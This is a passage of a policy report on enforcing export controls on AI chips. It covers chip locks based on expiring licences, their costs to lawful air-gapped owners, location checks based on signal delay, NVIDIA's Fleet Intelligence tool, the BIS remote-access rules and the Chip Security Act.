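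Advances in training methods are making both versions less useful. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) using machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. Such models are small by current standards, but if the methods scale up, a limit on traffic between pods would slow a large training run without preventing it. An expiring licence avoids this weakness because it meters each chip regardless of how the chips communicate.

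### How ready are these designs?

Ansari's survey, published in April 2026, rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to being built.

| Design | What the holder must obtain | Rating |
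|---|---|---|
| Licences that use existing security features | A signed licence file | Near-term |
| Licences that withstand a hostile state | A signed licence file | Requires R&D |
| On-chip meter for counting operations | Nothing, but licences depend on it | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Signed replies to fresh nonces | Requires R&D |
| Fixed sets enforced by the chips | Nothing | Speculative |

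These ratings are based on published work, not hardware tests, and where sources disagreed, the survey took the more cautious view. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Work that started in mid-2026 would reach wide deployment between the end of 2031 and mid-2034.

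The firmware paper's estimates were much more optimistic: three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version, and less than a year until existing chips could use it. The paper argued that the change was probably simpler than the one NVIDIA made in 2021 to limit cryptocurrency mining on some gaming GPUs, because a licence check does not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. Yet two years later Ansari cited a finding that no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms existed.

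Part of the gap comes from the estimates' different assumptions about who holds the chip. The H100 already counts operations and clock cycles, but according to O'Gara and colleagues, users can reset these counters, because manufacturers built them to help programmers find faults. The counters give a company that wants to comply a convenient way to report its usage, but somebody who bought smuggled chips could reset them.

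O'Gara and colleagues distinguish owners who are barely willing to cheat, owners who would cheat if they could hide it, and owners who don't care whether anyone finds out. Many holders of diverted chips in China are in the last group, since it is legal there to buy, sell and repair them. A lock for a closed cluster therefore has to withstand this last group, and the designs for that are the least mature. A weaker lock could still be useful if it made each chip expensive to unlock, because a buyer of 10,000 chips would have to pay 10,000 times.

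### Chips already in a closed cluster

None of these designs helps with chips that smugglers have already delivered. Embedded off-switches and fixed sets depend on how the manufacturer builds the chip. A firmware licence could in principle be added later, but the holder of the diverted chip would have to install the update.

A holder has every reason to decline a firmware update. The existing firmware is on the cluster's own disks, and NVIDIA's signature on it remains valid. Rollback protection doesn't help, because it rejects old firmware only after someone has raised the minimum version stored in the chip. That happens on the chip itself, usually as part of the update the holder has declined.

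*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* suggests several ways to persuade owners to install the update. A government could make it compulsory or a condition for favourable treatment of future export applications, and the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. These measures might work well on a cloud company that plans to buy more chips next year. But the holder of a smuggled chip can't lawfully buy more, has no warranty, and may live where the government has no authority.

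The manufacturer could bundle the licence check with new drivers that owners want for other reasons. Some holders of diverted chips might then install it, perhaps without noticing. But an owner who knew about the check could keep the older driver. Keeping it would add to the slow decline that cut-off clusters already face, but would not make them stop by a set date.

The chips already smuggled into China will run until they break, become obsolete or pass to someone else, whatever Congress or NVIDIA decides now.

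An update would still be worthwhile for lawful chips that someone diverts later. If the owner installs the licence check while the chip is in good standing, and raises the minimum firmware version, the check stays with the chip when it is resold or stolen. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, chips sold before locks became standard would account for half of all NVIDIA computing power ten months later, and less than 4 per cent after four years. An existing closed cluster could still do the same amount of work as before.

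### Representative Foster's licence proposal

In the United States, the main political supporter of operating licences is Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist who designed computer chips. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) describes his original plan to require chips to report their location and to prevent them from starting up without a proper licence under the export rules. Reuters noted that the second measure would be technically more complex.

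Only the location part went into the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 with Foster as a co-sponsor. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a draft bill that is apparently this one. The draft did not require kill switches, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and left the question of slowing chips down to a later feasibility study.

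Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill. Even if enacted, the act would help the authorities find diverted chips but would not let them switch the chips off.

Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in late 2026 that he would introduce a stricter proposal in 2027, under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate. Two news reports of the interview describe the check differently. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, on the Israeli news site Ynet, reports that the chip would need an active licence to run at all.

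The difference between those two versions determines whether revocation works in a closed cluster. A chip that checks its licence only when it connects to a network can run unlicensed in an air-gapped building for years, while one that checks before it computes, and again when its allowance runs out, will stop even there. Foster has not published a text that specifies which version he means or how long a licence would last. If Congress passed a law in 2027 and manufacturers began work then, the first locked chips would reach the market between 2028 and 2031, based on the development times Ansari cites.

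## What would chip-level locks cost lawful owners of closed clusters?

Hospitals, governments, armed forces and companies also run AI on machines with no outside connection. An expiring licence would stop their chips as well as a smuggler's unless the next licence arrived. Every lawful owner would therefore have to renew on time for as long as the chips were in use.

### Lawful owners with no outside connection

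Some lawful offline deployments are publicly known. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had set up a GPT-4 model for US intelligence agencies in a cloud isolated from the internet. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, runs OpenAI models on Venado, a supercomputer with NVIDIA chips, and moved the machine to a classified network in 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a letter in which American trade associations claim that "many data centers" are air-gapped, but the quoted passage gives no number.

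For an intelligence agency, the renewal request may be a bigger problem than the renewal itself, because the list of chip IDs sent to the regulator shows how many chips the agency has, and repeated requests show roughly how heavily it uses them. A US agency could probably share this information with an American regulator whose staff had security clearance, but hardly with a panel of several governments.

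A laboratory like Los Alamos would worry more about interruptions, since a few lapsed licences can hold up a computation that spans thousands of chips. It could renew licences during planned maintenance with little disruption. A power cut would be harder to deal with, because Petrie's embedded off-switches would require staff to carry fresh nonces out of a classified building and bring signed replies back before any chip could work.

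Hospitals often come up in this debate, mostly as hypothetical examples of owners that locks would harm. NVIDIA lists CT scanners, MRI machines and air-traffic radar among the uses of its GPUs, but doesn't say that any of them run offline. The licensing proposals concern the most capable AI chips, so many processors in such equipment would probably not need a licence.

Suppose a hospital reads emergency scans on a small disconnected cluster of H100s. If a license renewal fails on a Friday night, doctors may have to manage without the cluster until the regulator's office opens on Monday. The hospital has the same duty to renew as a company with 10,000 chips, even though its cluster is too small to train a leading model.

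If the rules covered only exported chips, the two American deployments could escape the duty, but an allied defence ministry could not. If the regulator were American, the ministry would need a foreign government's signature every few weeks to keep its own computers running.

### How often would a lawful cluster stop?

Suppose each renewal has a 1 per cent chance of failing, because of a lost storage drive, a mistake in the list of chip IDs or a closed office. If the owner renews as each licence runs out and keeps no spares, the expected number of stoppages a year is 0.01 × 365 / L, where L is the length of the licence in days. The table compares this with the computing that a diverter of 10,000 chips could still do on one last full licence, at the rate per chip assumed earlier.

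| Licence | Stoppages a year | Average time between stoppages | Operations left to a diverter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.12 | About 8 years | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 7 days | 0.5 | About 2 years | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 day | 3.7 | 100 days | 3.5 × 10²³ |

Replacing a 30-day licence with a 1-day licence cuts the computing a diverter can do after discovery by a factor of 30, but it also multiplies the lawful owner's stoppages by 30. In the earlier example, where the authorities took 90 days to discover the diversion, the shorter licence cut the diverter's total computing by only about a quarter. Very short licences therefore make sense only if the authorities discover diversions quickly.

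The time lost also depends on how long each stoppage lasts. With 1-day licences and six-hour stoppages, a cluster would lose about 22 hours a year, which most owners could tolerate. A remote site that needed three days to get each replacement licence would lose 11 days a year.

The 1 per cent has to apply to the whole batch of licences, so for a cluster of 10,000 chips, the chance of an error on any one chip's licence must be about one in a million. If the chance were one in a thousand, ten chips would miss each renewal on average, and a job that used every chip would stop at almost every renewal.

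Keeping a spare licence helps a great deal if failures are independent. A cluster with 1-day licences and one spare stops only when two renewals in a row fail, which would happen about once in 27 years. A diverter would have at most two days of computing left. Compared with a single 30-day licence, this arrangement stops the cluster less often and gives a diverter less computing time.

Offline owners have most reason to fear failures that affect many renewals at once. If the regulator's signing office closed for five days, every cluster with 1-day licences and one spare would stop. Among clusters without spares, about 71 per cent of those with 7-day licences and about 17 per cent of those with 30-day licences would stop, because their licences would run out during the closure. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, partly to leave time to restore contact, if necessary by satellite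 or by carrying storage devices to the site.

### China's summons and NVIDIA's refusal

The prospect of a lock caused trouble for NVIDIA before any law required one. On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned the company over security risks in the H20, a less advanced AI chip that it sold in China. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents. Its notice cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. In the English version in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it also cited American AI experts as saying that NVIDIA's "remote shutdown" technology was already mature.

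NVIDIA denied that its products had any backdoor, meaning a hidden way round the normal security checks. Five days after the summons, the company published a longer statement in English and Chinese, the Taipei Times reported. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA said that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that such features would help hackers, create single points of failure and damage trust in American technology. It compared a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake.

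NVIDIA accepts monitoring and maintenance software that is optional and under the user's control. This condition rules out any effective lock, whether or not the manufacturer tells buyers about it, because a smuggler would turn an optional lock off. Better engineering therefore can't fully settle the disagreement, which is partly about whether anyone except the owner should be able to limit what a chip does after its sale.

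A week after NVIDIA's statement, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Beijing had been urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work. So suspicion of a lock may reduce sales even if no lock exists. But China is the main target of the export controls and wants to build up its own chip industry, so its reaction is a poor guide to what buyers in, say, Brazil or Germany would do.

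NVIDIA moved further towards tracking in November 2026, when it said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool does not lock the chips.

### A new target for attackers

The same chip designs go to smugglers' suppliers, American hospitals and allied armies, so a flaw in the lock could affect all of them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, warns that security mechanisms such as offline licensing could create a backdoor that lets attackers disable a chip and the systems that depend on it. Older chips might also keep a flaw after manufacturers had fixed it in newer ones. The center adds that a shutdown in health care could endanger lives if the wider system had no safe way to cope.

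Both the Center and NVIDIA cite the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. A researcher at AT&T found a serious design flaw in 1994, and only one commercial phone contained the chip.

The comparison with the Clipper chip suits a secret switch better than an openly documented licence. Clipper gave outsiders a way to read private messages, whereas a licence check needs no access to the owner's data and no incoming stop command that a hacker could forge.

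A lawful air-gapped cluster with such a lock would therefore be safe from a forged shutdown order sent over the internet. But a bug in the licence check's software or circuits might stop a chip that has a valid licence. Petrie's explicit design goals include preventing this and keeping the locks from leaking data, but nobody has yet built and tested the chip.

Expiring licences also give attackers a target outside the chip, the regulator's signing key. A thief who copied the key could sign unlimited licences for smugglers. An attacker who destroyed every copy would do lawful owners far more harm, because nobody could renew a licence. Under the embedded design, the chips would then stop permanently, since the matching public key is part of their circuits. NVIDIA's warning about single points of failure therefore applies to openly documented licences too.

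Petrie proposes storing the keys in specially protected hardware, keeping encrypted backups in several places, and using different keys for different batches of chips. With ten equal batches, losing one key would stop a tenth of the chips instead of all of them. Each extra backup reduces the risk of losing a key but gives a thief another place to find it.

### The power to refuse a renewal

Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many countries would find it unacceptable for whoever controls it to gain leverage over them. A government already has power over a buyer when it decides whether to approve an export, but once the chips have arrived, it can usually do little to stop a lawful buyer from using them. A renewal duty would extend the government's power over the chips' whole working life.

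Regulators might delay licences for reasons other than smuggling. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, suggests that they could do so more broadly if someone discovered very dangerous capabilities in a leading AI system. Some people would count this as a benefit, but it gives a foreign bank that has broken no rule a reason not to rely on chips whose licences another government can let expire.

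One reply is to put general rules in the chip instead of leaving decisions to an official. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that if all chips follow the same rules, whoever sets the rules can't easily single out one owner. But a chip can apply a rule only to what it can detect. If the authorities learn of a diversion from a customs record or an informant, someone has to act against particular chips. An expiring licence can therefore stop diverted chips only if it gives someone power over individual owners.

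Governments could share that power by requiring several signatures on each licence. How they count the signatures makes a large difference to reliability. Suppose there are three signers, 7-day licences and a 1 per cent chance that any one signer fails to respond:

- If one named signer is enough, the owner can expect about 0.5 stoppages a year.
- If all three must sign, the figure rises to about 1.5, and any one government can shut the cluster down by refusing.
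- If any two of the three are enough, the owner can expect a stoppage about once in 64 years, provided the failures are independent.

The two-of-three rule protects lawful owners best, both from accidents and from pressure by a single government. But a government that discovers a diversion has to persuade at least one of the other two to withhold its signature, because the diverted chips keep running if both keep signing.

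No government has yet agreed to such an arrangement, and Ansari found that nobody has designed one in detail. He also found no prototype for the related idea of several parties jointly approving training runs, and no settled answer to what should happen when a signer doesn't respond.

### Foreign buyers and chips without locks

American trade groups expect even location tracking to drive customers away, so they would presumably object more strongly to a lock. ITI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a tracking mandate would suggest growing US government control over American AI products and push core customers towards alternatives. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which opposed the same bill, warned that unproven features could damage trust in American chips (SIA 2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says that extra components and processing could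 make chips slower and use more power, and that buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backs the tracking bill, replies that if the United States can't prevent diversion, it will have to restrict sales to whole regions, which would also give buyers a reason to look to China. Petrie similarly argues that manufacturers might be allowed to sell locked chips to customers who can't lawfully buy any now.

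Both effects are plausible, for different buyers. A company in a country excluded by the export rules would gain from a locked chip, because it cannot lawfully buy any chip now. A German company that can already buy an unlocked chip would only take on a new risk. None of these organisations gives sales figures showing which group is larger, and most have a stake in the answer.

How far locks push buyers towards unlocked chips also depends on whether rivals can supply them. The Action Fund notes that China can't currently meet world demand, so many buyers might have to accept a lock or wait. That could change before locked chips become common, since the first are unlikely to appear before 2028. A rival chip without a lock would attract both lawful owners worried about missed renewals and the buyers the lock was meant to stop.

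Any lock that gives an outsider power over the chip risks losing buyers' trust, and keeping the lock secret would make that risk worse. Buyers who know about a licence can read the terms, keep spares and plan for failures, but discovering a hidden switch would give them reason to suspect every chip they had already bought from that manufacturer.

### Easier terms for offline owners

A cluster with no network can still receive licences if someone carries them in by hand. The owner can send the regulator a list of chip IDs once, and the regulator can then keep signing new licences without receiving anything more from the site. A classified laboratory could therefore bring in the small licence files without sending anything else out.

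Owners could stockpile licences unless each chip attests that it has used its earlier ones, and that attestation has to be sent off-site. If a regulator waived this requirement for secret sites and issued each chip a 30-day licence every month, an owner that ran its chips only every other month would have about six months of unused licences after a year. A thief who took both the chips and the licence files could use them all.

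Slowing chips down when a licence expires would disrupt lawful owners less than stopping them. Under RAND's proposal, in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1 per cent of normal speed, a hospital model that analyses a scan in two seconds would take more than three minutes. That might be acceptable for routine scans, but not for a service with hundreds of patients waiting. Ten thousand diverted chips running at 1 per cent for three years would do just over a third of the work they could do at full speed under one 30-day licence.

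A higher minimum speed would help the hospital more, but it would help diverters too. At 20 per cent of full speed, the hospital would wait ten seconds. The diverted chips would do about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations in three years, nearly twice what they could do in 120 days at full speed. A regulator could instead allow full speed for a short grace period, but diverters would get the same, so this amounts to issuing a longer licence.

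Limiting locks to chips exported to high-risk places would spare most lawful owners. O'Gara and colleagues suggest licences for chips going to countries where theft or resale to places under export controls is more likely. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would instead tighten export controls only for chips without certified security features. Manufacturers could then choose between adding the features and facing stricter limits on sales.

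If locks were required only on chips shipped to certain countries, American laboratories and hospitals would not need renewals. The burden would fall on lawful buyers in places such as Malaysia, who would have to depend on a foreign regulator because of what other people in their country might do.

Smugglers could also simply buy chips in places where they are sold without locks. The GPUs that Fanyue Gong's workers allegedly relabelled in American warehouses would have received a lock only if someone had discovered their true destination before they left the country. Locking every chip at the factory would close that gap, but it would put the renewal duty back on American owners.

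## What can be enforced from outside when the chip cannot be reached?

Before a chip reaches a closed cluster, people have to sell it, ship it and find a building with enough electricity to run it. Any of them can refuse, and many work where the US or a cooperative government can enforce its laws.

| Stage | Who has leverage | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Manufacturer, reseller, licensing agency | Refuse the order | The buyer may be posing for someone else |
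| Shipment | Customs officers, carriers | Stop or seize the goods | Labels and paperwork may be false |
| Installation | Landlord, manufacturer's engineers | Refuse space, count the chips | Chips can leave after the count |
| Operation | Auditors, whoever checks location | Notice missing chips | Needs the owner's cooperation |
| Resale | Licensing agency, lenders, buyers | Refuse the deal | Some countries allow trade in smuggled chips |

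Diversion is easiest to stop at the sale, because a seller who refuses a doubtful order has no chips to track down later. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how exporters can search company filings for hidden links to restricted owners. Exporters can use these searches to screen buyers, but not to find out what buyers do with the chips afterwards.

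According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, NVIDIA has removed half of the Asian companies on its list of pre-approved buyers and told cloud providers to provide at least 51 per cent of their computing services to customers outside China.

Landlords also have leverage. In April 2026 the Malaysian landlord of Megaspeed, the cloud company with the missing GPUs, ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another provider. That could power nearly 50,000 H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including their share of the server and cooling. The landlord didn't need a lock in the chips to do this, but no landlord has this leverage over a chip owner with its own building and power supply.

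### How a delay-based location check works

Once a chip is running, an outsider can estimate how far away it is by timing its replies. The method relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers in known places, and on the chip's existing ability to sign an attestation. A check has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends it back.
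3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the chip's certificate.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

The greatest possible distance is

d = v × t / 2

where v is the speed of the signal and t is the time for the round trip. No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 150 kilometres of distance. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly, which makes the true distance smaller still.

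Suppose a company declares that its chips are in Johor, and a landmark server in nearby Singapore gets a reply after 6 milliseconds. The chip must be within 900 kilometres of the server. This rules out China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, a range that includes both Johor and Shanghai. It could also be close by, because the network might have been busy or the owner might have added a delay. The owner can't make the signal travel faster, so the check can confirm that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away.

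The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply. If signing takes 10 milliseconds, the reply from Johor arrives after 16 milliseconds and the distance limit grows to 2,400 kilometres, which no longer excludes Hainan. The server therefore needs the chip's shortest possible signing time so that it can subtract it from the delay.

Avellar considers this method relatively cheap and close to real time, but notes that it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, since a boxed chip can't respond.

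A chip in a closed cluster can answer a landmark server only if someone connects the chip to a network, runs the software that passes on the nonce, and lets the answer out. The owner of an air-gapped cluster does none of these things, and the owner of a connected cluster can choose not to install the software. If no answer arrives, the server's request times out and the chip keeps running.

### What silence is worth

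A chip's failure to respond can still be useful evidence if someone expected a response. A seller who knows that a company took delivery of 5,000 chips, and that all of them stopped responding in March, has a reason to ask what happened. This evidence is weaker when many chips in lawful use also fail to respond.

Suppose a manufacturer has exported 100,000 chips to a region and smugglers have diverted 2,000 of them, none of which respond to the manufacturer. If 10 per cent of the other 98,000 also fail to respond, because they are air-gapped, broken or still in boxes, the manufacturer sees 11,800 unresponsive chips. Only about 17 per cent of these are diverted, which is far too few to justify accusing the owners of all 11,800.

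Now suppose that lawful offline owners can account for their chips in another way, so that only 0.5 per cent of the lawful chips remain unexplained. The manufacturer is left with 2,490 unexplained silent chips, and 80 per cent of them are diverted. The diverted chips behave as before, and silence is better evidence of diversion only because lawful owners have accounted for their own chips.

An owner that keeps its chips offline could explain why they don't check in by letting an auditor inspect them. The auditor can have each chip sign a nonce inside the building and take away only a list of results. The government that runs a classified site could do the audit with its own staff.

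Avellar suggests checking the chips' location first, then requesting a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. If the inspector finds that the chips are gone, the company named in the export papers as their holder may face fines or prosecution, even if nobody ever finds the chips.

This liability would worry an established cloud company that has property and staff and needs more chips next year. A shell company with an empty bank account can close down instead, leaving the authorities to pursue the people behind it.

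A seller can also stop further deliveries if it hears nothing from the servers it has already delivered. In the Super Micro case, the alleged purchases ran for about two years. If the seller had stopped deliveries after three months because it had heard nothing from the first servers, and purchases had been evenly spread, the buyer would have received only about an eighth of the servers. The servers the buyer had already passed on would have kept working.

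### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in late 2025, can already do some of this. Customers install it to monitor the health, integrity and location of their GPUs. Earlier in 2026, NVIDIA reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in it to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA went further, saying it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool. According to CBS News, the data will help the Commerce Department audit which chips these companies have and where the chips are. NVIDIA also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

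NVIDIA told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the Fleet Intelligence tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. The number of monitored GPUs should rise as neoclouds enrol, but the announcement doesn't mention universities, manufacturers or other buyers that run chips for themselves.

Tom's Hardware reported before the November announcement that NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the new requirement or what penalties it will impose. A cloud company might therefore be able to enrol some of its GPUs and leave out the rest, unless NVIDIA compares the enrolled chips with its sales records.

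NVIDIA's real leverage is its control over future supply. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. A holder of smuggled chips has no such approval to gain, so it lacks this incentive. NVIDIA's chief executive acknowledged a wider limit when he told senators on 3 December that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

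### The remote-access rules

Many Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, issued rules against such rentals, titled *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rules took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

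The rules require a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in, or with a parent company in, China, Macau or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. At the rate per chip assumed earlier, 750 H100s would do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, nearly a third of the operations in the 54-day portion of Meta's Llama 3 training.

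A data centre that already exceeds the limit has 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it misses the deadline, it may face restrictions on future exports. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

The rules still apply after a chip is exported. If a data centre first serves local customers and later rents the same chips to Chinese companies above the limit, it needs a new authorisation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this requirement applies even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale.

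BIS already expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The exporter can act on a refusal to answer because it still has the chips.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips going to American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

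The legal basis for restricting remote access may be weak. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it this power, apparently believing that it needed one. NVIDIA has asked Congress to write the authority into law.

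These rules can work well where a Chinese customer rents chips from a foreign operator. A closed cluster in China whose user owns the chips has no such operator. The rules might even increase demand for smuggled chips by making renting harder, though it is too early to see any effect on sales or prices.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which would impose a broader tracking duty, is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported the next day that the act had changed little and that congressional leaders would soon release the bill's final text.

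A detailed public version, dated 28 June 2026, is Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Under this text, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether smugglers have diverted a chip, and the text allows several kinds:

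- regular on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- regular statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it still has all the chips
- location checks using landmark servers
- any other method that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. An ordinary cloud company could use location checks, while a lawful offline site that needs an alternative, such as an air-gapped laboratory, could accept audits instead.

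The text also allows the final rule to require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. BIS would then learn of the failure without anyone having to prove diversion first. But the department doesn't have to include this requirement, and if it does, it decides who must report.

Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (which would restrict where a chip works), or hardware changes for location checks. It also does not cover chips inside the United States.

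Industry disagreed about whether tracking was feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking duties "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster said in an interview in *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's staff had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. But two weeks after that report, NVIDIA announced its own location requirement for neoclouds, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

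The act would cost the government very little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version a House committee approved in March would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That would pay for ten extra staff at BIS to write regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't mention inspectors, so the CBO presumably expects companies to carry out most of the audits.

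### Who would inspect the sites?

Inspectors can look for chips that don't respond, which a location check can't do. Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but costly, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. An inspector needs to test only a sample of the chips. If 5 per cent of the chips at a site are missing or are dummies, an inspector who picks 60 at random from the owner's list and has each one sign a nonce has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that can't. If half are missing, testing five chips gives a chance of about 97 per cent.

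Most of the cost of an on-site inspection comes from getting a qualified person to the site and into the building. A video inspection avoids the journey by having the auditor direct someone at the site to walk through the building with a camera and show particular machines. Avellar warns that owners can stage a video more easily than a visit, for example by using AI to generate the images.

Surprise matters for both methods because an owner that expects a visitor may prepare dummy servers, as in the Super Micro case. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the act calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the wording in Huizenga's text supports the criticism. The Commerce Department could add this requirement in its regulations.

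An inspection also cannot show that the chips will still be there a week later. Jensen Huang said that NVIDIA had counted every one of Megaspeed's GPUs. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying, because chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The count could have been accurate when NVIDIA made it, even if the chips in Shanghai came from Megaspeed, which nobody has shown.

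BIS is poorly equipped to do much of this itself. As of July 2026, Avellar describes it as short of money and dependent on outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar doesn't expect that to be enough.

Private auditors could do some of the inspections, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. Exporters can also inspect, although they have a financial reason not to examine a good customer too closely. An independent auditor would have less reason to overlook a problem if BIS could withdraw its accreditation for poor work.

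### Searching for undeclared data centres

Location checks and audits start from a list of known buyers. If the chips have gone missing, investigators have to search for them without an address.

One way to look for diverted chips is to compare a site's power use with the equipment it has declared. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 10,000 H100s use about 14 megawatts. If a company imports that many and its site never uses more than 7 megawatts, an inspector might ask where the rest are, although the company may have too few customers, since idle GPUs use less power. A site that uses far more power than its declared equipment needs could be running undeclared chips.

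Satellite images can show the cooling equipment, electrical substations and construction work at a large data centre. They are less useful for finding 1,000 H100s, which need only about 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an existing building. Investigators also cannot identify the make of a chip from images or electricity bills. China has many data centres that operate openly, so investigators may know where a building is without knowing whether its racks contain smuggled NVIDIA GPUs, lawful ones or Chinese chips.

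Records are more specific, as the military purchasing documents and the Shanghai bank filing showed, but only some holders leave them.

Informants can supply what the documents omit, and a large cluster depends on many people who know about it, including brokers, technicians and repairers. Suppose 50 people know where the chips came from, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of telling an investigator. If they act independently, the chance that at least one tells is about 39 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent over three years. With 20 people and a 0.5 per cent chance each, the three-year figure falls to 26 per cent.

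Those figures are illustrations, and there is no established estimate of the chance of finding a hidden cluster. The closest published figure is Epoch AI's assumed detection rate of 10 to 80 per cent for whole smuggling operations, but detecting an operation may not reveal where the chips are now.

### A cluster in a state that refuses inspectors

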